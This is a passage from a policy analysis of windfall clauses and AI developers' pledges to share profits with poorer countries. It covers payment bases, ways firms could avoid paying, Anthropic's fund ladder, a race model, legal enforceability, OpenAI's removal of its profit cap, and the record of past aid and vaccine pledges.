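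AI developers are a long way from either case. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, and even with no costs its profit would be $50 billion below the lowest threshold. It actually made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

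A chipmaker could cross the threshold first, because developers' spending is revenue for their suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. A chipmaker can sell to both Anthropic and its rivals, directly or through cloud companies. If it kept half its revenue as pre-tax profit, it would reach the $118 billion threshold with $236 billion in sales. That is about 3.4 times what Anthropic owes its suppliers over those 12 months, though cloud companies and landlords will keep part of that money.

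If only AI developers signed a clause, the chipmaker would owe nothing under it. The 2020 report defines a firm as one that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning windfall profits, a definition that may not cover a company that mainly sells chips. Whoever drafts a clause should name the suppliers it covers and ask them to sign too.

### How profits escape

Shifting profits between subsidiaries would not help a firm avoid its windfall payment, because consolidated accounts cancel out payments within the group. Multinational companies commonly use this method to avoid tax. A subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the group's patents, and subsidiaries elsewhere pay it large fees to use them, so the profit appears in the low-tax country.

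But a firm can still move profit outside the group. A supplier that also owns shares in a developer can take its return as higher prices instead of dividends, which would reduce the developer's profit and any payment based on it. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish an inflated price from a fair one. Anthropic's suppliers include companies that own part of it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it finance and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November.

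A firm can also reduce what it owes by splitting up. If the imagined developer earning 5 percent of GWP became five independent companies earning 1 percent each, the total owed would fall from $955 billion to $53 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a contract term that extends the clause to all of the signatory's affiliates. Companies with separate shareholders are not affiliates, so the contract would also have to bind any business the signatory spins off and base the amount owed on their combined profits.

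Timing is easier to manipulate. A developer that earned 0.5 percent of GWP one year and 2 percent the next, with GWP unchanged, would owe about $251 billion over the two years. If its accountants could spread the profit evenly, it would owe $139 billion. The total bill rises smoothly, as O'Keefe and colleagues say, but the rate on the next dollar jumps from 1 percent to 20 percent at the threshold, and that rate is what matters to someone deciding when to report a profit. Averaging profits over five years before applying the brackets would remove much of the advantage.

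Reinvestment lowers profit without any deception. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its $974 million operating profit turned into a loss, which means its quarterly costs rose by about $7 billion. A developer that keeps spending like this could dominate its industry for years and owe nothing. The requirement of competitiveness makes this hard to prevent, because penalising investment would favour rivals that had not signed.

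Accounting rules can have a similar effect. Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion in 2026, mostly because the company had risen in value, which made notes that investors could convert into its shares more valuable. A clause that counted all income before tax would have deducted the whole charge from profit. A contract should therefore specify which gains and losses count.

Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI. In *The Missing Institution*, she warns that firms can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching the thresholds indefinitely. She considers these weaknesses reason enough to redesign the clause, and proposes tighter definitions, stronger enforcement and other sources of money.

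### Revenue, market value and computing power

The table compares five bases for a payment, with rates chosen for illustration. The amounts show roughly what each would have produced from Anthropic.

| Base | Amount from Anthropic | What an outsider would notice if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, using the windfall function | Nothing | Revenue and market value rise for years, but profit stays below a threshold |
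| 1% of revenue | $332 million for nine months of 2026 | Partner companies start to record the sales, or prices fall while use grows |
| 0.1% of market value each year | $1.5 billion at the flotation price | The bill changes sharply from year to year, or the firm borrows to pay it |
| A fixed 846.8 million shares | $70 billion once, in shares | The share price collapses, or the stake shrinks as a percentage of the company |
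| 1% of spending on computing | About $700 million over the next 12 months | AI use grows much faster than spending, or data centres move beyond the reach of the levy |

Revenue is hard to hide, and companies want investors to see it. But a charge on revenue falls even on firms that are losing money. At 1 percent, it would have added $170 million to Anthropic's loss in the third quarter. If every company in the supply chain had to pay, the charge would also count the same money several times. When a customer pays a developer $100, the developer may pay $60 of it to a cloud company, which spends $30 on chips. The three companies together would be charged on $190 of revenue, while one company that made its own chips and ran its own data centres would be charged on only $100.

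O'Keefe and colleagues consider market value an "especially promising" base, since a company that tried to depress its own share price would anger its shareholders. But the company may owe money in a year when it has made none. Share prices also move quickly. Anthropic's value rose from about $1.5 trillion at the flotation price to about $2 trillion when trading opened the next morning. The day after that, as Zinner notes, the shares fell back almost to the flotation price of $83 before closing at $88.91. A pledge based on market value should therefore use an average over several months, and it could let the company pay in shares.

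A levy on computing power or electricity would start earlier than one on profits, and it could apply to a developer that never makes a profit. Both computing power and electricity are easy to meter. But as chips and models become more efficient, developers can do more with the same hardware and electricity, so the levy would collect less relative to the value of the AI. An electricity levy also needs a separate meter for AI, because the same data centre may store photographs or stream films. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, which would make AI more expensive in poor countries too. A government that imposed the levy would decide where the money went and might keep it in its own country. A developer could avoid that by promising the payments in a contract.

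These charges on developers capture little if the gains go to the companies that use AI. Competition could make the models cheap, and an insurer or retailer that automated its offices would then make most of the profit. Yelizarova suggests that developers give large companies access only if they agree to pay into a global fund when they use AI to replace much of their workforce. She acknowledges that this depends on developers working together. Otherwise, a customer could switch to a developer that doesn't impose the condition, or to a model that anyone may download.

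### Shares as the base

Shares give their holder a claim on a company's future profits, with no threshold to reach first. A gift of shares gains value as investors expect more from the company, even if it reinvests everything it earns. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, made this argument for giving OpenAI's nonprofit a stake then expected to exceed $100 billion, writing that the nonprofit's resources would grow as the company did.

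The windfall function pays more than a fixed stake only when profits are extremely high. Ignoring tax, a 5 percent stake in a company is a claim on 5 percent of its profit, from the first dollar. Under the windfall function, a firm gives away 5 percent of its profit only when it earns about 1.27 percent of GWP, or $1.5 trillion. At 5 percent of GWP, the windfall payment would be more than three times as large as the stake's share of the profit.

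Shares also have weaknesses. A fixed number of shares becomes a smaller percentage of a company when the company issues more, as Anthropic did when it raised its offering from 825 million to about 980 million shares. Anthropic also grants shares to staff. Its board approved grants of about 91 million shares after June 2026, roughly half a percent of the company, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. And a stake in one developer is worth little if another company collects the profits. Yelizarova points out that equity works best if the recipient gets it early, before anyone knows whether developers, cloud companies, chipmakers or their customers will gain most. A fund could reduce this risk by holding shares in all four groups.

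Some designs combine shares with a profit trigger. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a nonprofit bonds that it can convert into shares only if the company earns windfall profits. The other shareholders would then give up part of the company's future profits, and the company would not have to pay out a large sum in a single year. Another design caps what each investor can earn and gives away the rest. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

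### Anthropic's ladder

Anthropic's fund starts with a fixed stake of 846.8 million shares, and the board may add up to 2 percent of the company's shares for each 50 percent rise in the company's value. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed the starting point for measuring those rises. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, gives it as the flotation price of $83, which would put the first threshold at about $124.50. The shares opened at $111.50, within 11 percent of that threshold, but would have to rise 42 percent from their later closing price of $87.64 to reach it.

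Accounts differ on whether the ladder's steps compound. Mint refers to each "successive" 50 percent rise, which suggests that the second step is 50 percent above the first, at $186.75. UA.News measures rises against the flotation price, which would put the second step at $166 and the third at $207.50.

Past prices make the compounding version more plausible. Investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025, according to Protos, so the price rose almost fifteenfold in the 20 months before the flotation. A compounding ladder that started at $5.61 would have had six steps by then, worth another 12 percent of the shares. If each step had instead been a fixed rise of half the starting price, there would have been 27 steps, worth 54 percent. A company seems very unlikely to plan to give away more than half its shares that quickly. A ceiling on the fund's stake would prevent this, but Business Today noted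 in October that Anthropic had not said whether one existed.

The next table assumes that the steps compound and that Anthropic has 18 billion shares throughout.

| Step | Share price | Fund's value if the board adds 2% at every step | Fund's value if the board adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $83.00 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| 1 | $124.50 | $150 billion | $105 billion |
| 2 | $186.75 | $293 billion | $158 billion |
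| 3 | $280.13 | $540 billion | $237 billion |
| 4 | $420.19 | $961 billion | $356 billion |

By the fourth step, $605 billion depends on the board's decisions. Reuters reports in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (2026), carried by KSL, that the additional shares are at the board's discretion, so the board may decline at any step. A trust separate from the ordinary shareholders elects four of the seven directors, which may make refusal less likely. A recipient should still count only on the figures in the last column.

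The ladder also fails the requirement that the total bill should never jump. When the price passes $124.50, the board has to decide whether to give away another $45 billion in shares at once. The other shareholders would still be much better off than before the rise, losing 2 percent after gaining 50 percent. But if the price reached the step for a day and then fell, people could dispute whether the company had met the condition. Anthropic could avoid both problems by using an average price and adding shares gradually, such as 0.4 percent for each 10 percent rise.

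Mint describes the ladder as following the share price, but Reuters describes it as following the company's total value. The difference matters because selling many new shares would raise Anthropic's total value even if the price of each share did not rise.

### A large payment later or a small one now

In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what a windfall clause would cost a firm with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. They discounted future payments at about 10 percent a year, roughly the return investors expect from internet software companies. The expected cost was $649 million in 2010 dollars, only about 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor, gave in 2015. A rate of exactly 10 percent gives a cost closer to $1 billion, which is still small.

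This makes the clause easy to sign, but it also means that a recipient who discounts at the same rate should value the promise at no more than $1 billion. That value depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent, which a patient public institution might use, the same promise is worth about $48 billion. A late payment therefore suits a firm that cares little about costs in 2060 and a recipient that can wait, but not a family that can't afford malaria treatment this year.

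The best argument for a late payment is that it works like insurance. The firm pays when AI profits have become most concentrated, which may also be when poor countries have lost their export industries to automation. A small payment now does little to protect against that outcome. Waiting can also increase the gift. A fund that had sold its Anthropic shares in March 2025 would have received about a fifteenth of their price at the flotation.

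But nobody knew in March 2025 that the price would rise so much, and Anthropic's shares have already lost more than a fifth of their opening price. A donor that keeps all its shares in one company is betting with money it has promised to others. Early payments also let the distributor find its mistakes while the sums are small, which is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to pay something before a windfall. Even the $820 million a year from the imagined technology company would be enough to test payments in several countries.

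The payout from the windfall function is too uncertain to be a developer's whole pledge to low-income countries. An irrevocable stake with a minimum yearly payout would be a better base. If Anthropic's fund paid out 3 percent of its value at the flotation price, it would provide about $2.1 billion in the first year. The developer could then add the 20 percent and 50 percent brackets in case its profits become enormous, at little expected cost today.

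## Making the promise binding

A windfall clause costs a developer far less when it signs than when it has to pay. In the 2060 example from O'Keefe and colleagues, the firm's expected cost is $649 million at signing, compared with $488 billion a year once it owes the money. The firm also collects much of its reward early, because goodwill and easier hiring begin with the announcement.

Developers may also sign because they fear taxation or expropriation, and a voluntary gift looks better than a tax of the same size. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it to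 avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

A firm has less reason to keep its pledge once the windfall arrives, because it has already enjoyed the goodwill and the managers who signed may have left. A developer that earned 5 percent of gross world product would owe about $955 billion for one year, so it could spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists and still save money by escaping the pledge. Firms also become less willing to sign as a windfall starts to look likely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

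### A model of joining and leaving

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used game theory to work out when competing developers would join a clause and when they would leave it. They extended a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which firms race to build AI that transforms society. The model has four main parts:

- Each firm has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could build the AI without precautions.
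- Each firm chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.
- Enmity, e, measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with disaster. At 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to the firm as its own.

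The winner's payoff is its safety level, s, and each loser's is (1 − e) × s, so e is the fraction of the winner's payoff that a loser misses out on. If firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second firm. The leader therefore takes risks when its lead is small.

A windfall clause adds two numbers. The winner gives away a share, t, of its prize, and "donation enmity", d, measures how bad firms consider the donation compared with disaster. If d is 0, a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money. The payoffs become:

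- winner: (1 − t × d) × s
- loser: [(1 − t) × (1 − e) + t × (1 − d)] × s

Losers also value the donations, so coming second is less bad and the leader can be more careful. The table shows the effect when the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2.

| Share of the prize the winner gives | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
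| 16% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Every firm gains from the clause here, even the one that ends up paying. But the windfall function would take 16 percent from a developer earning 5 percent of gross world product, and that rate makes the race only slightly safer. The large benefits require much higher rates than O'Keefe and colleagues suggested.

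Bova and colleagues find that firms would often sign a windfall clause before anyone knows who is ahead. In their standard two-firm example, firms would sign even a clause that gave away the whole prize, as long as donation enmity was no more than about 0.4. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous and firms more eager to sign. Firms that learn their positions first would often still sign, because the leader can then choose the smallest pledge that makes the race fully safe.

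Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to leave a clause during the race, but their formulas give reason to doubt this. A leader whose lead is at least e is already fully safe, so a clause only costs it money. That leader is also the firm most likely to owe the money, and it would gain by withdrawing. In the two-firm example, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead in 56 percent of races.

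The results also depend on how much firms value the donations. If a firm's owners value a donated dollar at five cents, donation enmity is 0.95, and a leader that knows its position will sign only if the race would otherwise have about a 95 percent chance of ending in disaster. Firms will therefore sign more readily if the money goes to causes they already like, which may not include clinics in low-income countries.

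The model assumes that one firm wins and that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout can block it. It also leaves out the winner's decision whether to pay. With a 50 percent pledge and a donation enmity of 0.2, a firm that had won safely would raise its payoff from 0.9 to 1 by keeping everything, a temptation that only law, force or reputation can remove.

### Five legal forms

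The table compares the main ways to give a pledge legal force under American law.

| Form | Who could sue | What they could ask for | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a distributor | The distributor, and anyone else to whom the contract gives rights | The unpaid sum, damages or, sometimes, an order to perform | The firm and the distributor together |
| Provision in the company's charter | Shareholders | An order against acts that break the charter | The board and a majority of shareholders, unless the charter demands more |
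| Irrevocable gift of shares | The new owner, as a shareholder | Dividends, votes and the usual protections for shareholders | The donor cannot take the shares back, but the company may issue more |
| Ownership by a trust or foundation | Usually a state attorney general | Removal of managers or repayment of misspent money | Its managers, within its rules, and sometimes a court |
| Public benefit corporation status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | An order to weigh the public purpose properly | The board and a majority of shareholders |

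A contract is the easiest of these to tailor to a windfall. American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which the distributor could do by setting up programmes and publicising the donor. Courts are also lenient towards charities seeking to enforce pledges. In an example from the *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a person promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate must pay the rest. California and New York, however, require evidence that somebody acted on the promise.

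Anthropic's founders have called their pledges "revocable", which makes it harder for a charity to enforce them by arguing that it relied on them and was misled.

The parties to a contract can rewrite it. If a developer's managers choose the distributor's board, the two sides could agree to reduce the payment, and nobody else might be able to object. To prevent this, the contract could give low-income governments, or an independent body acting for their citizens, the right to sue and to veto amendments. O'Keefe and colleagues take a similar idea from the law professor Geoffrey Manne, who proposes that a charity give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor its managers and take them to court. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

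Public benefit corporation status gives poor countries much less. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that foreign governments could sue such a company in American courts if it neglected its mission. Delaware, where many of these companies are registered, allows such suits only by shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 23 November, a finance ministry could qualify with about 22,800 shares. But it could only argue that the directors had failed to balance profit against the company's purpose, and could not demand a payment that the company had never promised.

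### Whether directors may sign

Directors manage other people's money, so a shareholder might argue that they have no right to promise it away. O'Keefe and colleagues test this argument under the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Its courts follow the business judgment rule, which means they seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision by directors. Gifts must also be "reasonable", and judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide.

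The only Delaware case on the size of a gift is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, about a company's donation to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. The court allowed the gift without deciding which figure was right.

Under the illustrative rates, a windfall clause could take more than 10 percent of a firm's profit once the firm earns about 1.9 percent of gross world product, or $2.25 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it with stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that he later exercised for a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The grant was reasonable because nobody could know at the time how much it would be worth.

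This reasoning works well for a firm with a 1 percent chance of a windfall in 2060, but less well as the windfall comes closer. If the firm had a 10 percent chance of owing the same sum each year, starting in ten years, the expected cost would be $170 billion. That is more than a tenth of Anthropic's value when it went public, and its directors would struggle to identify a benefit of similar size.

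Delaware judges have also limited how generous directors can be. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, defended a measure against a minority shareholder by saying that it protected the site's public-service culture. The court rejected that defence, so a board that signs a windfall clause should record its business reasons for doing so. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to be generous.

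A windfall clause becomes harder to challenge as time passes after a company signs it. Shareholders generally have three years from the signing to bring a claim, and later payments do not restart that period. Even if a court found that the directors had breached their duties, it would probably not cancel the rights of an innocent distributor. The court did block a bidder's contractual rights in a takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon, but the judge thought the bidder had helped to shut out a competitor. A distributor controlled by the firm's own managers might look less innocent than an independent one.

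Chinese company law may be more favorable to corporate giving because it requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", although nobody can enforce that provision. O'Keefe and colleagues call their reading of Chinese law preliminary.

### What a court could order

If a firm admits it earned a windfall but refuses to pay, the distributor can sue for a known debt. Earlier and subtler breaches are harder to remedy. For example, a developer might move a promising business out of the clause's reach before outsiders know what it is worth. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the law offers no satisfactory remedy for a developer's breach. Common-law courts usually award money, and they order a party to perform its promise only when money would be inadequate.

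In a forum comment, Will Greenman asked whether courts might base damages on the contract's expected value at signing. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the distributor would then receive $649 million, about half a day of the payments it had lost. The parties could agree on the damages in advance, but Greenman considers this a partial solution, since a distributor would still prefer a court order requiring the developer to perform the contract, and courts do not enforce sums they regard as penalties.

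A developer could reduce the need for a court by putting up collateral when it signs. It might place shares with an independent trustee, who would release them to the distributor if the developer missed a payment or refused an audit. The distributor would then own shares that the developer wanted back.

A more serious worry is that a firm with a windfall could overpower the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Critics on the forum add that lawyers must draft the clause on a tiny budget, while the firm can later spend trillions looking for loopholes. One reply is that each extra lawyer helps less, until the result depends on the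 judge and the evidence. That reply is reasonable where courts are independent, but weak if the government depends on the firm.

### Managers and the race

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a clause might mainly benefit the people who run AI companies. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of a firm earns 10 percent of its profits. If the clause takes half the profits and he chooses the recipients, he has 5 percent to spend on himself and controls another 50 percent. An executive with strong political interests may prefer this arrangement, and his rivals may race harder to stop him from gaining that control.

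The objection applies to Bova and colleagues' model, which assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner instead gives half the prize to its favourite causes, its donation enmity might be 0 while the losers' is 0.8. With the lead and enmity used in the table, the chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 40 to 31 percent. The same pledge raised it to 72 percent when both sides liked the recipients.

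A commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues intended the money to go to bodies the developer did not control. Larks answered that no firm had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have great influence over any trust their firm did set up. Larks also expects little from boards, because many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or fill the board with friends. In the post, Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. The candidates include all people equally, the United Nations and the American government. If several developers named the same low-income recipients, none would have to fear a rival's choice of causes, and the recipients would have stronger grounds to sue.

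A clause could also weaken careful firms by sending investors to competitors that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest paying the distributor in shares, so that a signatory can still sell new investors another class of shares with a better claim on windfall profits. But the distributor would receive less if the firm sold many of those shares. Delaying the clause until every major competitor has signed would avoid the problem, but the clause might then never take effect.

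### How OpenAI removed its profit cap

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the nearest thing to a windfall clause that a leading developer had adopted. In 2019, the company set up a for-profit business controlled by its nonprofit and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Returns above an investor's cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap was part of the business's legal structure, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited it as a precedent.

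The cap lasted six years. In May 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would move to ordinary stock. He said the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AI, but did not suit a field with many strong competitors. Investors had also pushed for the change. SoftBank, which led OpenAI's funding round that year, could invest less if the company failed to restructure by December. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26 percent stake and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

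Whether the nonprofit got a good bargain depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old rules, it received nothing until total returns reached the maximum that everyone else could collect under the caps, and everything after that. It now gets 26 percent from the first dollar. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the old rules would have paid it more once total returns passed about 1.35 times that maximum. The nonprofit is now more secure in ordinary outcomes, but it gave up most of the money it would have received in the extreme outcome that the cap was meant for.

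The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the exchange. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and nonprofit control. The nonprofit's board had agreed to it, but the public it exists to benefit had no vote. The legal form of OpenAI's promise gave it some protection, since the nonprofit had to receive something in return for the cap. But the holder of a right to future payments can usually trade it away. A pledge to low-income countries would be safer if their representatives had to approve any such trade.

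### Who can change Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's flotation brought in many new owners without giving them much control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders and employees hold special voting rights. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anyone judging the company's pledges would need to check whether its current charter still allows this.

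Different people can change each of Anthropic's commitments:

- The board could move the Public Benefit Fund's shares back to the parent company, unless the fund's rules forbid it.
- Each founder can revoke his or her own pledge.
- Anthropic's donation-matching plan binds the company more tightly. An employee who has already given away shares because Anthropic promised to match them has a strong claim if it refuses.
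- The board and shareholders can change the company's public benefit purpose by amending its charter.

The trustees could choose directors who insist on large and early payments from the fund. But the trustees' task is to keep Anthropic to its mission, which doesn't require a payment to any particular country. Anthropic could make the fund much harder to reverse by moving the shares to a foundation with an independent board. If it wants to keep an LLC, it could give an outside body a veto over changes to the fund's rules.

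### What the home government can take first

A private contract cannot stop a government from taxing a windfall. Larks points out that a firm could owe more than it earned, because the clause applies to profit before tax and American law limits the deduction for donations. In the clause's 50 percent bracket, a firm donates 50 cents of each additional dollar. If the government raised its profit tax to 60 percent and let the firm deduct donations worth at most 10 percent of its income, the tax would take at least another 54 cents. Larks suggests measuring profit after tax, which would solve the problem but let the government take its share first.

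O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a fair global tax should replace payments under the clause, but a badly designed national tax should not. An independent body would decide whether a new tax qualified. Poor countries could lose out if an American tax cancelled the clause, because money meant for the world would go to the US Treasury, and Congress would decide how much to send abroad.

A government could also take shares instead of profits and put them in a national wealth fund. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a version in which the fund pays dividends and gives voting rights to a chosen group of people, possibly everyone in the world. Buying the shares would be very expensive, and many companies have defences that take effect when an investor acquires as little as 10 to 15 percent of the stock. Under the US Constitution, a government that seized the shares would have to pay fair compensation.

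Nationalisation would put every unpaid promise at risk. Bostrom compares AI developers with defence contractors, which have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. AI developers may be easier targets for nationalisation because they could earn far more while employing few people, and the public may blame them for lost jobs. The US government also has milder tools, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets it force companies to put its orders first.

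A recipient can limit this danger by receiving shares early and selling many of them. A foundation that exchanged its AI shares for investments spread across several countries would lose little if one government seized one company. But it would also give up part of the gain if the AI company became extraordinarily profitable.

### Open ownership as an alternative

Bostrom himself proposes letting people all over the world invest in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Under "open global investment", the developers would be publicly listed companies or something close to that. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The home government would still regulate safety, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes.

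The proposal relies on self-interest more than promises. If pension funds, wealthy families and foreign states all own part of a developer, they will oppose its expropriation. Bostrom adds physical protections, such as placing data centres in several countries. One possible device would switch off the developer's data centres unless enough of the participating countries kept sending approval signals. A government might see this as a security threat and refuse to allow it.

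Bostrom argues that open investment is fairer than nationalisation by the United States, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. A project that Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, and he estimates that stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. The difference comes mostly from investors in richer countries. A household living on $3 a day owns almost nothing in either case.

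He acknowledges that people in lower-income countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. One percent of Anthropic would cost $15 billion at the flotation price, a third of the estimated annual aid to low-income countries. Few of their governments could justify buying shares instead of funding schools or clinics, so a donor would have to provide the shares. Open ownership would make such a gift safer, because a government that wanted to seize the company would also have to confront its other shareholders.

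## How similar promises to poorer countries have been kept

Few AI developers' pledges have a due date, so it is too early to judge how well developers keep them. Governments, billionaires and drug companies have a longer record. The table compares what these donors paid with what was due under eight of their promises, most of them to poorer countries.

| Promise | Made in | Amount and date due | Amount paid | Delay |
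|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worth 0.7% of national income | 1970 | By 1975; about $469 billion for 2025 | $174 billion in 2025 | More than 50 years |
| Climate finance | 2009 | $100 billion a year by 2020 | $83 billion in 2020, $116 billion in 2022 | Two years |
| Vaccines through COVAX | 2020 | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | About half on time, nearly all by the end of 2023 | Two years |
| The Giving Pledge | 2010 | Half of each signatory's wealth, by death or in a will | Eight of 22 dead American signatories had given half | No deadline for the living |
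| Cali Fund | 2024 | About $1 billion a year | $10,588 by November 2026 | 20 months since it opened |
| WHO influenza framework | 2011 | $28 million a year, plus vaccines in a pandemic | Most of the money; no influenza pandemic since | Some late payments |
| Pandemic agreement's sharing annex | 2025 | Rules by May 2026 | Nothing due until governments agree on the rules | At least a year |
| Seabed revenue sharing | 1982 | A share of revenue once production starts | Nothing | Nothing due yet |

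### Aid and climate finance

In October 1970, the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income as official development assistance by the middle of the decade. It asked only for their "best efforts", and the United States never accepted the target. Donors as a group have never given much more than half that share. In 2025 they gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their income, according to the OECD (2026).

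Aid grew by almost a third between 2019 and 2023, then fell by 6.1 percent in 2024 and by a record 23.1 percent in 2025, after inflation. IISD's *ODA in historic decline* reports that the United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Before inflation, total aid dropped by about $41 billion in one year, almost as much as the estimated $45 billion that low-income countries receive. The fall was steeper than the OECD (2026) had projected a year earlier, so a finance ministry that relied on the projection would have budgeted for too much aid.

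A law does not necessarily make aid more reliable. Britain's aid reached 0.7 percent of national income in 2013, and Britain wrote that target into law in 2015. It cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, and in 2025 the government announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027. The law requires the minister to explain a missed target to Parliament, but gives nobody a way to claim the missing money. Norway and Luxembourg have exceeded 0.7 percent for more than twenty years without outside enforcement, because their voters and parties support it.

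At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. By the official count, they raised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. The shortfall over the first two years was about $27 billion.

Donors had not agreed how much each owed or what counted toward the target. The total includes loans at their full value, although recipients must repay them, and loans made up more than two-thirds of public climate finance in 2022. Oxfam, which counts only the benefit to the borrower and excludes projects with little connection to climate, put the real value for that year at $35 billion at most, and by that measure donors have never met the target.

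The same dispute about who owes what has slowed spending on nature. Developed countries also missed a target of $20 billion a year for biodiversity by 2025. At the UN biodiversity summit in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, some major economies wanted emerging economies to start paying too. Governments agreed to let new donors "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next summit in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

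### Vaccine doses and private fortunes

The World Health Organization and two vaccine organisations set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. It had supplied nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023, by which time far fewer people wanted the vaccines.

COVAX had more trouble getting vaccine doses than money. By June 2021, donors had promised $9.6 billion to the part of COVAX that served poorer countries, more than its target of $8.3 billion. But rich countries had already reserved much of the early supply, and in March 2021 India stopped exports from COVAX's main supplier as its own epidemic worsened. COVAX then relied on rich governments' surplus doses. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because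 the doses would soon expire.

In a shortage, a developer that had promised poor countries computing power or free use of its models could serve its paying customers first and give those countries whatever capacity was left. A promise of access therefore needs to specify a reserved amount and a delivery date, as a promise of vaccines does.

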